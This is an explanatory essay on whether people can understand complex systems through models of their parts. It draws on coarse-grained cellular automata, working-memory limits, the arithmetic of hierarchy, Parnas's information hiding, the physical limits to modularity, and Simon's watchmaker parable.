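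In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that this conclusion assumes people want to predict every detail, when they usually want much less. They tested the idea on the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the new colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

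Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of equal length and looked for ways to replace each block with a single symbol. They accepted a replacement only if two procedures gave exactly the same result for every possible starting row. The first was to run the original automaton for as many steps as a block has cells and then replace the blocks. The second was to replace the blocks first and then run a coarser automaton for one step. This is the condition for a closed description, applied to a system without chance. They found at least one such description for 240 of the 256 rules.

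Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black only if it and both neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The coarse row then follows the much simpler rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black. We can check this by working backwards. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only if five cells in a row were black one step earlier, which requires seven black cells two steps earlier and nine, or three whole blocks, three steps earlier.

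The prediction is exact, but it covers very little. In a random starting row, one block in 8 is black. After one coarse step, one in 512 is black, and after two, one in 32,768. The coarse description soon predicts an almost completely white row, while the fine pattern keeps changing in ways that rule 128 cannot predict.

Rule 110 is a stronger test because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so it certainly has no general shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that its coarse descriptions either keep nearly as much detail as the original or are trivial. They could reduce the 64 possible blocks of six cells only to 63 symbols. The trivial description rests on the fact that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. This lets anyone correctly predict that later rows won't contain the sequence, but that prediction is almost useless.

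They could not coarse-grain the other 16 rules, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped. Researchers have continued the search with better methods. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) cites a report that describes some elementary automata as irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that almost every cellular automaton may have some coarse description at a large enough scale. The table of rules for large blocks is enormous, but it contains no more information than the small rule that generates it, so it is full of regularities that a coarse description can use. They had no proof and relied on numerical experiments. One experiment counted an automaton as a success if some block could never appear after the first few steps, which is the trivial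 kind of description found for rule 110. Another excluded such trivial descriptions and found a similar trend, but it used artificial rules designed to contain little information. All of the automata were one-dimensional and made of identical cells, unlike the cells in an organism or the regions in a brain.

The experiments refute the claim that an irreducible system can have no simpler description, but whether that description is useful depends on what people want to know. Rule 184, for example, is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves forward whenever the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with one of three densities (empty, half full and full) and obtained a closed description of open road, flowing traffic and jams. That may be enough for a traffic planner, but a driver who wants to know when her own car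 will get through still has to follow individual cars.

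## What it takes for a person to grasp the whole

A correct model of the whole system helps people understand the system only if they *grasp* the model, meaning they can use it to explain, predict and answer what-if questions without leaving all the work to a computer. The fourth premise of the hope requires this grasp. A person could have the 6502's complete circuit as a computer file, and even a program that runs it, and still not grasp it.

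People can have a model that they cannot fully run. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe a dispute over whether anyone understands aeroplane wings. Some experts point to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. But the equations become immensely complex for real turbulence, and manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels.

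People can also run a model that they do not grasp. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of Isaac Newton, who had to decide in the 1690s which of three results with dice was the most probable: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton calculated correctly that it was the first. He then explained this by dividing the dice into groups of six, as if the larger bets needed a six in every group, although two sixes in one group would do just as well. By that reasoning the first bet is the best with any dice, which is wrong:

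| Chance of a six on each die | At least one six in 6 dice | At least two in 12 | At least three in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (fair dice) | 67 per cent | 62 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1/4 (loaded dice) | 82 per cent | 84 per cent | 86 per cent |

Newton could have repeated his calculation for the loaded dice and got the right answer, but his explanation would have misled him.

Philosophers disagree about what grasping a system requires beyond calculating correctly. For Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules, for example, can see that heating it in a closed bottle will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as on the theory, so an engineer may find a model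 intelligible when a biologist does not.

Michael Strevens holds that people understand something when they grasp a correct explanation of it, which should include only the factors that make a difference. Textbooks often derive the law linking a gas's pressure to its volume by pretending that molecules never collide with one another. Strevens interprets this false assumption as a way of stating the truth that collisions make no difference to the law. Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a larger role, arguing that people can understand a subject partly through a model that is false but "true enough" for their purpose, because it displays features that matter in the real system.

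Both views allow us to treat a wire in the 6502 as carrying either 0 or 1, although its voltage passes through every value in between. This simplification works for finding what the chip gives for 80 + 40, but not for finding how fast the chip can run, because voltages take time to change. A person therefore grasps a model for some range of questions and may be unable to answer others.

### Bonini's paradox

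According to *Bonini's paradox*, a model becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as hard to understand as the system it represents. John Dutton and William Starbuck described the paradox in 1971 and named it after Charles Bonini, who had built a computer simulation of a business firm. Jonas and Kording's simulation of the 6502 is a good example, because with standard methods of analysis it was hardly easier to understand than the chip itself would have been. Detailed brain simulations and whole-cell models risk the same problem.

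A detailed model may be no easier to understand than the original system, but it can still be useful for experiments. Investigators can stop it, repeat a run exactly and change one element at a time, which they can rarely do with a living system. They can also use it to test simpler models.

Hierarchy lets people study a detailed description of a system a small part at a time. The levels of the 6502 together describe the chip down to its transistors, but a student reading about the one-bit adder has to think about only a few gates. How well this works depends on how much people can consider at once and how much of the rest they can safely ignore.

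### How much people can consider at once

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can remember about seven *chunks*, or groups of items they treat as single units. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan called seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and gathered evidence that the real limit is three to five chunks.

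The number of items a person can hold in memory depends on the material. In studies cited in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people recalled about eight digits and six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists disagree about what causes the limit. Some think memory has a fixed number of slots. Others, according to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, think people can spread a shared resource over any number of items but remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

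Connections may be harder to keep in mind than parts. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on a word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one that was not on it. They knew the words but lost track of which belonged where. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and also found a limit on how many words people could remember, in the experiment that often reused words from a small pool.

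Reasoning seems to have a similar limit. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed that this limit depends on how many relationships between elements a person can keep active. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain tested how many variables people can relate to one another. Participants looked at bar charts of invented data on everyday topics and chose the version of a written description that matched each chart. All 30 were academic staff or graduate students in psychology and computer science, with experience of interpreting such data.

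In the problems about cakes, for example, freshness and flavour interact if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones and the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. In a three-way interaction, a third variable, such as icing, changes how much the flavour affects the preference for fresh cakes. Each variable had only two values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars and a four-way interaction needed 16. To keep the amount of material about the same, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

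Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. The investigators concluded that four variables are about the limit. The sample was small and the task unusual, so the exact number may not hold elsewhere, and a person with pencil, paper and a formula can handle more. What matters for the fourth premise is that participants did better with two three-way problems than with one four-way problem, even though both contained 16 bars. People can cope with many variables if they can deal with a few at a time, and a good division into modules lets them do so.

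The participants also became less confident as the problems became more complex (University of Queensland, 2005). Outside the laboratory, people may not notice that a task is too complex for them. According to the university, an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision.

Scientists may make the same mistake. Jolly and Chang note in *The Flatland Fallacy* (2018) that psychologists have produced mostly two-factor theories of emotion, moral judgement, decision-making and much else. They find it implausible that the mind is so simple in every respect, and suspect that researchers prefer theories they can understand to theories that predict well. Their evidence is indirect, and they note that the pattern may also arise because psychology students learn mainly to run two-factor experiments. Still, a person may be able to grasp a description only because it leaves out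 something important, and we need to test its predictions to find out whether it does.

### Why chunks help, and when they fail

*The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates chunks with the digits 911 007 101 123. Twelve digits are too many for most people to hold separately, but anyone who recognises 911 as an emergency number and 007 as James Bond's code can remember each as one chunk. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of paragraphs, which are made of phrases, which are made of words, then letters, then strokes.

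A familiar chunk can be as easy to remember as a single item. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan prevented people from silently rehearsing a list, those people recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. But in experiments described in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recall tended to fall as the number of items rose, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. The mathematical model that best fitted these results allowed some chunks to break down into their components.

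Reasoning with a chunk is also risky because the answer may depend on what is inside it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, recognised that people who combine several variables into one lose access to the relations among them. Speed, for example, is a chunk made from distance and time. A driver needs only the speed to know whether a car is breaking the limit. But to work out how the average speed changes if a trip covers twice the distance in three times the time, the driver has to consider speed, distance and time separately.

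The voltage divider is a more troublesome chunk. "It halves its input" is easy to remember, but it omits the fact that connecting a load makes the description false. A chunk eases the limits of memory only if its description includes everything that passes between the chunk and the rest of the system, so convenient names cannot make up for a bad division into parts.

### The arithmetic of hierarchy

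If any two of a system's 10,000 parts might affect each other, an investigator has

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs to consider. Suppose instead that the parts form a hierarchy with a span of ten. Each group has ten members and therefore 10 × 9 / 2, or 45, pairs.

| Level | Number of groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 10 parts | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| Groups of 100 parts | 100 | 4,500 |
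| Groups of 1,000 parts | 10 | 450 |
| The whole system | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 1,111 | 49,995 |

The total is exactly a thousandth of the original number, and the investigator has to consider only 45 pairs at a time. At one minute per pair and 40 hours a week, the work would take about 21 weeks instead of 400 years.

Almost all of the reduction comes from pairs of parts in different groups of ten. The hierarchy replaces these 49,950,000 pairs with 4,995 pairs of groups. This loses nothing important if the groups affect one another only through their interfaces. But if just one in 10,000 of the omitted pairs has an effect of its own, the investigator must also learn 4,995 exceptions.

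Even 45 pairs are too many to hold in mind together. A person can study them one after another if their effects add up, as the forces between planets do. If the effects combine like those of the variables in the cake problem, counting pairs understates the difficulty, because nine parts that can each be on or off have 512 combinations, and each combination may affect the tenth part differently. A span of four would suit human memory better. The investigator would have about 20,000 pairs to study in all and only six at a time, but there would be seven levels and about 3,300 groups, and the investigator would have to describe each group's interface correctly.

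Repetition reduces the work much more. If all the groups at each level were alike, the investigator could study one group per level, which makes four groups and 180 pairs. Simon's square of 64 letters shows how repetition and hierarchy work together. Its eight rows of eight letters divide into 16 blocks, each two letters wide and two letters high. With one symbol for each block, the square looks like this:

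```
a m r h
m a h r
r h a m
h r m a
```

Only four different blocks occur. Block *a* has A and B above C and D, *m* has M and N above O and P, *r* has R and S above T and U, and *h* has H and I above J and K. The top left quarter of the square, *w*, has *a* and *m* above *m* and *a*. The top right quarter, *x*, has *r* and *h* above *h* and *r*. The whole square is *w* and *x* above *x* and *w*. Each of these seven definitions uses one symbol for the name and four for the contents, so the description has 35 symbols.

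Anyone who has the definitions can find a letter without writing out the square, by choosing one of four parts at each step. For example, the sixth letter in the fifth row is in the bottom right quarter, *w*. Within *w*, it is in the top left block, *a*, and the top right letter of *a* is B.

Simon pointed out that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. Sixty-four random letters can be divided into blocks of four, but nearly all the blocks would be different, so naming them would make the description longer. Hierarchy alone can still reduce how much a reader faces at one time, but a short description of the whole also requires repetition or some other regularity.

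### One level at a time

A student may understand the 6502's gates, then its adder, then its instruction cycle, without ever having them all in mind at once. One reason to say that this student understands the whole chip is that they can answer many questions by working from one level to the next. For example, if a program goes wrong whenever it adds two negative numbers, the student can trace the error to the overflow flag and from there to a broken carry wire. Each step needs only one or two facts from the previous level.

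Other questions have no such path, such as how much current the chip draws at a particular instant. That depends on how many of its 1,018 resistors are connected to ground, which the description in terms of registers and instructions does not include. The student would have to add up small contributions from all over the chip, or let a computer do it.

Moving between levels is also harder if a person has to leave one level unfinished while working on another. Jolly and Chang cite research on sentences whose clauses interrupt one another, such as "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped". In many languages, speakers rarely nest clauses more than two deep, and writers rarely more than three. Books have more levels than that, but readers can finish a paragraph, remember its point and go on to the next. A deep hierarchy need not be hard to follow if each level produces a short result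 that is all the level above needs.

Long mathematical proofs are a favourable case. Mathematicians divide them into lemmas, which are smaller results with their own proofs. Someone who has checked a lemma can use its statement and forget its proof. The statement works well as an interface because a lemma remains true wherever people use it.

In rules for thinking that he drafted in the 1620s, Descartes advised people to run through a long deduction repeatedly until they could almost see the whole of it at once, because he thought checking it step by step was not enough. He had a point, since a reader who has verified every line of a proof may know that the theorem is true but not why, or which step would fail if an assumption were changed.

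However, readers can close much of this gap by learning an outline that shows which lemmas the proof mainly depends on and where each assumption matters, and looking up the details when they need them. The same standard seems reasonable for the 6502. A student who knows each level and how it depends on the level below understands the whole, at least for questions that the interfaces can answer, but knowing the levels only as separate subjects isn't enough.

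### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of whether they meet this standard. In a study described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

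Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Their initial overestimate is known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is not just general overconfidence. Researchers have found it in experts and children as well as adult novices.

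One likely reason is that people confuse different levels of a system. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for an account of the parts, and suggests that people answer the easier question. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* attributes the illusion to the mistaken belief that understanding at one level automatically brings understanding at a deeper one. Hierarchical descriptions carry a particular risk of this mistake. Someone who has learnt that the 6502 contains an adder knows what that part is for, and may easily believe they could explain how it works.

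Asking people for an explanation is therefore a better test than asking whether they understand. A precise model can help too, though researchers disagree about how much. Shiffrin and colleagues warn that a model that predicts well can strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people take its success as proof that they know the causes. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, sees formal models and preregistration (recording plans and predictions before seeing the data) as good ways to expose the illusion. Both can be right, because a failed prediction shows that something is wrong with the model, while a successful one is little evidence that the person using it could answer a new what-if question.

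Shiffrin and colleagues also argue that scientific understanding is rarely or never complete. Heck agrees that explanations are always incomplete, but he thinks scientists can avoid the illusion by treating them as provisional. The fourth premise should not require complete understanding, since nobody could have that even of a can opener.

### Individual and collective understanding

Some projects are too large for any one person to understand in detail. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He concluded that either individuals can know things that only other people have evidence for, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

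The best argument that a group can understand a system collectively starts from what understanding lets people do. Engineers who between them know every part of a machine can explain its faults and predict the effects of changes by consulting one another. A person who studies a system one level at a time does something similar when consulting last month's notes. If that person can understand the whole without having it all in mind, it is hard to see why a group of people who talk to one another cannot.

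The best counterargument is that a group can produce correct answers that none of its members understand. Thousands of clerks, each following the rule for one gate in the 6502, could slowly run Donkey Kong without knowing that it was a game. Even a group of experts may miss a conflict between two parts unless someone knows enough about both.

The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, supports a position between these two. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete because he mistakenly believed a colleague had finished one large case. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part only in 2004, in more than a thousand pages. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a similar error, in which people who know they don't fully understand something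 assume that the best experts do. Division of labour makes this error easy, because each member of a group can assume that somebody else has checked.

But the proof also had an outline that individual specialists could follow, so they could tell what was missing and what would fill the gap. A group is much better off if at least a few members understand the top level, the interfaces and the evidence that each part works, because those members can direct a question to the right colleague and notice when two answers conflict. People may need no more understanding than this to design a treatment or repair a machine. It is less than many scientists hope for when they say they want to understand the brain, since each of them would still have to take most of the explanation on trust.

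## Designed systems: how engineers keep parts separate

Machines are the best evidence that people can understand a complex system through models of its parts, but engineers have to work to keep those parts separate. They choose the boundaries, pick components that barely affect one another, and accept a design that is slower, larger or more expensive as a result. Their methods show what to look for in a cell or a brain.

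### Information hiding

In the early 1970s, programmers already divided large programs into modules but had little advice on where to divide them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that makes an index. The program takes a list of lines, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end to produce every rotation, and prints them all in alphabetical order. "The old mill" also yields "old mill the" and "mill the old", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

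Parnas expected most programmers to make each step a module. One module reads the lines into memory, others build a table of rotations, sort it and print it, and a master module runs them in turn. The modules work directly on shared tables, so the programmers must first agree on their exact layout.

In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module specifies how the program stores characters. Other modules get a character by calling a function with its line, word and character numbers. They get the characters of a rotation in a similar way, whether the program has stored that rotation or computes it on request. Parnas called this principle *information hiding* and compared the two designs on five decisions that programmers might later want to change.

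| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected with information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Making an index of the rotations instead of storing them in full | Rotation, sorting and output | Rotation |
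| Sorting the whole list at once | Sorting and output | Sorting |

Parnas also thought that people could understand the second design one module at a time, whereas the first made sense only as a whole. He called this a subjective judgement. His evidence was slight, since the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two and Parnas picked the five changes himself. But the reasoning holds for programs of any size, because changing a design decision affects only the modules that rely on it.

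A module's specification can easily reveal too much. Parnas's own specification fixed the order of the rotations, although no other module needed to rely on that order. He called this a design error because it ruled out a version that produces the rotations in alphabetical order from the start and leaves nothing to sort.

The two designs could even produce identical running programs, because modules divide the programmers' work and the source code they read. Frequent calls between modules slow a program down, so Parnas suggested that a tool copy one module's code directly into another, as compilers now often do. He warned that the boundaries between modules might then be unclear in the final code. Someone who studied only the running program could therefore miss the modules its programmers relied on.

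### Why gates combine so well

A programmer can ignore the hardware only because its parts rarely disturb one another in unplanned ways. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) gives the example of a chip that treats any voltage between 0 and 0.5 as a 0 and any voltage between 4.5 and 5 as a 1. Each gate also *restores* its signal, producing an output closer to the ideal voltage than its input was, so small errors don't add up from gate to gate and exceed this tolerance. As the input rises from 0 to 5 volts, the output stays nearly constant, switches sharply in the middle, and then stays nearly constant again.

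Suppose interference adds an error of 0.4 volts on the way into every gate, always in the worst direction, and each gate passes on a tenth of the error it receives. The error is 0.4 volts at the first gate, 0.44 at the second and 0.444 at the third. However long the chain, it never exceeds

0.4 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.444 volts,

which is within the tolerance of 0.5. Amplifiers that simply copied their input would pass on the whole error. It would be 0.8 volts at the second amplifier, already too much, and 4 volts at the tenth.

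Most digital chips use a clock to prevent errors from voltages that are still changing. Registers take in new values only at fixed moments, which engineers space far enough apart for even the slowest path between registers to settle. The faster paths have to wait, so engineers give up some speed to be able to describe the chip simply.

Loading is a minor problem too, because a gate draws almost no current from the gate before it. In the earlier example, the second voltage divider had only four times the resistance behind the first one's output. Whitney puts the corresponding ratio in digital chips at six or seven orders of magnitude. One output can still drive only a limited number of inputs, a limit called *fan-out*, because each extra input makes the output slower to change. To drive more inputs, engineers insert amplifiers, which take up space, use power and add a delay.

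A gate behaves in a chip as it does in isolation, so engineers can design a chip in two stages. First they design and test a library of standard components, which can take hundreds of people and millions of dollars. Then they combine these components into systems without having to study each one again.

### Why a gearbox is not like a chip

Around 1987, DARPA, the American defence research agency, urged Whitney and his colleagues to "get smart" and design products such as missile seeker heads the way others designed chips. They replied that this was impossible for physical reasons. A chip processes signals, so only the logical meaning of its voltages matters and the power can be tiny. A jet engine has to deliver power, so engineers can't reduce the power without losing the function.

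One side effect on a chip is that a signal on one wire can disturb another, but designers can move the wires apart. In a mechanical system, the most dangerous side effects, such as vibration, can be about as powerful as the main function. Whitney says that engineers must balance a jet engine's rotor to within about a hundredth of a per cent, or it will explode.

When one part powers another, the second also affects the first. A propeller slows the turbine that drives it, so engineers have to match the two. Whitney says they would need a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan to get the kind of mismatch that keeps logic gates separate.

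Mechanical parts also tend to have several jobs. The case of a car's automatic transmission carries the driving load, holds the fluid, dampens noise and keeps the gears in position. Using a separate part for each job would make the car heavier and bulkier. But an engineer who changes the case to make it quieter must check that it still does its other jobs.

Whitney compares a microprocessor with 3 million parts, which took about 300 people three years, with a car of some 10,000 parts, which takes 750 to 1,500 people about four years. The car takes at least a thousand times as much work per part. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because its designers repeat a few kinds of part millions of times. An aeroplane with 3 million parts takes 5,000 people five years, or only about 28 times as much work per part as the chip. Many of the aeroplane's parts are presumably fasteners, which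 mechanical engineers can take from a catalogue.

But high power alone does not prevent modularity. An electric kettle may use more than 2,000 watts, yet people plug kettles into standard sockets without consulting the power company. If the kettle has a resistance of 22 ohms and the 230-volt supply has a resistance of 0.3 ohms, switching on the kettle lowers the voltage by only about 3 volts. Lamps on the same supply hardly dim, because it can deliver far more power than one kettle needs. An aircraft designer can't use an engine with that much spare capacity. Whitney accepts that a modular approach sometimes works for mechanical products, but not when weight, space or energy is very limited. He also concedes that real chips are not perfectly modular, because components packed too closely can overheat one another.

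The comparison between chips and machines suggests that engineers can keep parts separate when:

1. each part draws little from its neighbours compared with what they can supply
2. errors shrink as they pass from part to part
3. side effects such as heat and vibration are too weak to disturb other parts
4. each part has one job
5. each part relies on nothing about the others except what the interface specifies
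6. the system has enough spare space, power or time to pay for the other five.

People can still understand a system that fails some of these conditions, but they need richer models and more tests of the assembled system. In *Assumptions and Biases*, Whitney (2006) taught that engineers must test the parts of such systems separately and then together. None of the conditions requires a designer, so researchers can look for them in organisms too.

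### How far a change can spread

Because of the hardware, programs meet the first three conditions with almost no effort from programmers, but whether they meet the fifth depends on how the programmers write them. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) compares two programs in this respect by mapping the dependencies in Linux, an operating system that volunteers developed in the open, and Mozilla, a web browser that began as a company's private product.

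They recorded the dependencies between source files in a table with a row and a column for each file. If code in file A calls a function in file B, A depends on B, and a change to B may require a change to A. If B also depends on C, a change to C may reach A through B. The *propagation cost* is the share of all ordered pairs of files, counting each file paired with itself, in which the first depends on the second directly or through others. It is therefore the average share of files that a change to one file might affect.

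Propagation cost depends on how the calls are arranged as well as how many there are. If a system has four files, and A calls B, B calls C and C calls D, then A depends on four files, B on three, C on two and D on one, counting each file as depending on itself. That makes 10 of the 16 pairs, a propagation cost of 63 per cent. If A instead calls B, C and D directly and they call nothing, there are still three calls, but the propagation cost is only 7/16, or 44 per cent.

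The first public version of Mozilla had a propagation cost of about 17 per cent, meaning that a change to one file could affect, on average, about 17 per cent of the program's files. The figure for a version of Linux of similar size was about 5 per cent. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to about 3 per cent. In a program of 1,700 files, this would reduce the average number of files a change could affect from about 290 to about 50.

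*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, in its published version, suggests that open and commercial development tend to produce different structures, but calls the results exploratory. Two programs are too few to support that conclusion, especially as a browser and an operating system do different jobs. The redesign is better evidence because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same product. It shows that developers can make a tangled program much more modular if they set out to.

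Many programs, though, have a core of tightly connected files surrounded by looser ones. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2010), in *The Architecture of Complex Systems*, examined 1,286 releases of 19 applications and found such a core in 75 to 80 per cent of them. The core files were often scattered through the program, where its designers could easily overlook them. In some applications the core grew as fast as the program, so dividing up the rest did little to limit how much a person had to consider at once.

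A count of calls can overstate or understate how much the parts of a system affect each other. In Parnas's information-hiding design, programmers can change how the program stores its lines without touching any other module. But nearly every module depends on line storage, directly or indirectly, so the count suggests that such a change could spread almost everywhere. The count also misses influences that involve no call, such as two programs competing for the same memory. It is still useful, since MacCormack and colleagues cite studies in which tightly connected components had more defects and changed more often.

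### Leaks and accidents

Programmers call a simplified description of a system an abstraction, and say that it leaks when the details it hides affect the people who rely on it. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. For example, a program that adds up a large table of numbers gets the same total whether it goes row by row or column by column, but one order may take several times as long because of how the computer stores the table.

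Spectre and Meltdown, two families of security flaws made public in January 2018, were far more serious leaks. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and according to its official description the discarded work has no effect. But that work can change which data the processor holds in its fast local memory, and therefore how long later operations take. Researchers showed that a program could use these timing differences to infer data it had no permission to read.

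The processor's official description specified the results of instructions but not how long they took. A model based on it predicted every result correctly but could not show whether secrets were safe. Manufacturers and software companies limited the damage with changes that slowed some programs, so part of the earlier gain in speed had come from weakening the separation between programs.

Unusual conditions can also connect parts that are normally separate. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, argues that we can treat a machine as isolated from its surroundings only while other things stay equal, and that rare events can break the isolation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about what happens inside industrial systems. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity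 and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that separate small failures can combine in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly recognise. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not help at first because workers had left their valves closed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open. The operators believed it was shut because of a control-room light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They also thought the reactor had too much water, because another instrument misled them, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each failure was manageable alone. Perrow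 added that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they give failures more ways to combine.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations and disagreed that such accidents are inevitable. They observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where people ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. The crews trained constantly and checked one another's work, and when the pace rose, decisions passed from the highest-ranking people to those with the most relevant knowledge. On this view, a good organisation can compensate for a lack of slack in the technology.

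A good safety record can't settle the dispute when accidents are rare. A type of plant that averages three serious accidents per thousand years of operation still has about a 5 per cent chance of having none in a given thousand years. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found so many near-accidents that he favoured Perrow's. The research on reliable organisations shows that people can manage such systems better than Perrow's theory suggests. But they do so partly by watching for interactions that nobody predicted, so their success is not evidence that models of the parts were enough to predict how the whole system would behave.

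### What modularity costs

In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) give three reasons for dividing a design into modules: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to prepare for an uncertain future. Designers first have to agree on *design rules*, the constraints that every module must obey. According to the summary of Baldwin's view in The Innovation Show's *The Power of Modularity*, these rules let people who had no part in the original design build compatible modules.

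Modules help when designers cannot predict whether a new version of a part will be better than the old one. Suppose a product has two parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. If designers can replace each part separately, they keep only the improvements and gain an average of half a point per part, or one point in total. If the parts fit together so closely that designers must accept both new versions or neither, the combined change is +2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −2 a quarter of the time. They reject the −2 outcome, so their total gain averages only half a point.

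Keeping parts separate also has drawbacks. Designers have to write the rules early, before they know which connections will matter most. Teams may duplicate work by developing rival versions of a module when the product needs only one. Two modules may each contain a part that they could have shared. Performance can also suffer, as with the calls between Parnas's modules. Whitney notes that chip designers who arrange standard components on a grid use the space less efficiently than they otherwise could.

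Too many modules can be worse than too few. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, a simulation study, found that dividing designs too finely made them unstable, while too much integration led designers to search too little and settle early on inferior designs. Suppose two teams make parts that fit only if both use the same units, but one part is metric and the other imperial. If each team switches to match the other's latest version, the parts will swap units in every round and never fit. A single team responsible for both parts would solve the problem at once.

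Optimisation tends to erode modularity because the best design that obeys rules for keeping parts separate is never better than the best design overall, and is often worse. If designers judge a product only by its speed, size or weight, they gain whenever they let one part do two jobs or use another part's internal signals, as the 6502's overflow circuit does. Until about 1980, according to Whitney, chip designers could shape individual devices to fit the available space. He thinks this freedom would have made it impossible to design complex chips quickly.

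An automatic search can break the separation between parts much more than a human designer does. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The chip's makers had intended its cells to work as separate logic gates, but Thompson gave the circuit no clock and scored it only on how well it distinguished the tones. The final circuit worked, but some of its cells affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson could not fully explain how it worked, and it performed worse when he moved it to another area of the same chip.

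## Evolved systems: why cells might have modules, and whether models of their parts combine

Nobody designed the cell, so if cells have modules, something other than design must have produced them. Simon proposed an explanation in a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to stop and any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora joins ten parts into a stable subassembly, ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Hora therefore loses at most a few minutes' work when the phone rings, while Tempus can lose almost a whole watch.

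### The watchmakers' arithmetic

Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part. Simon compared the two men using three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, and Tempus only one.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts on average and Hora about five, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus completes about 44 of every million attempts and Hora about nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

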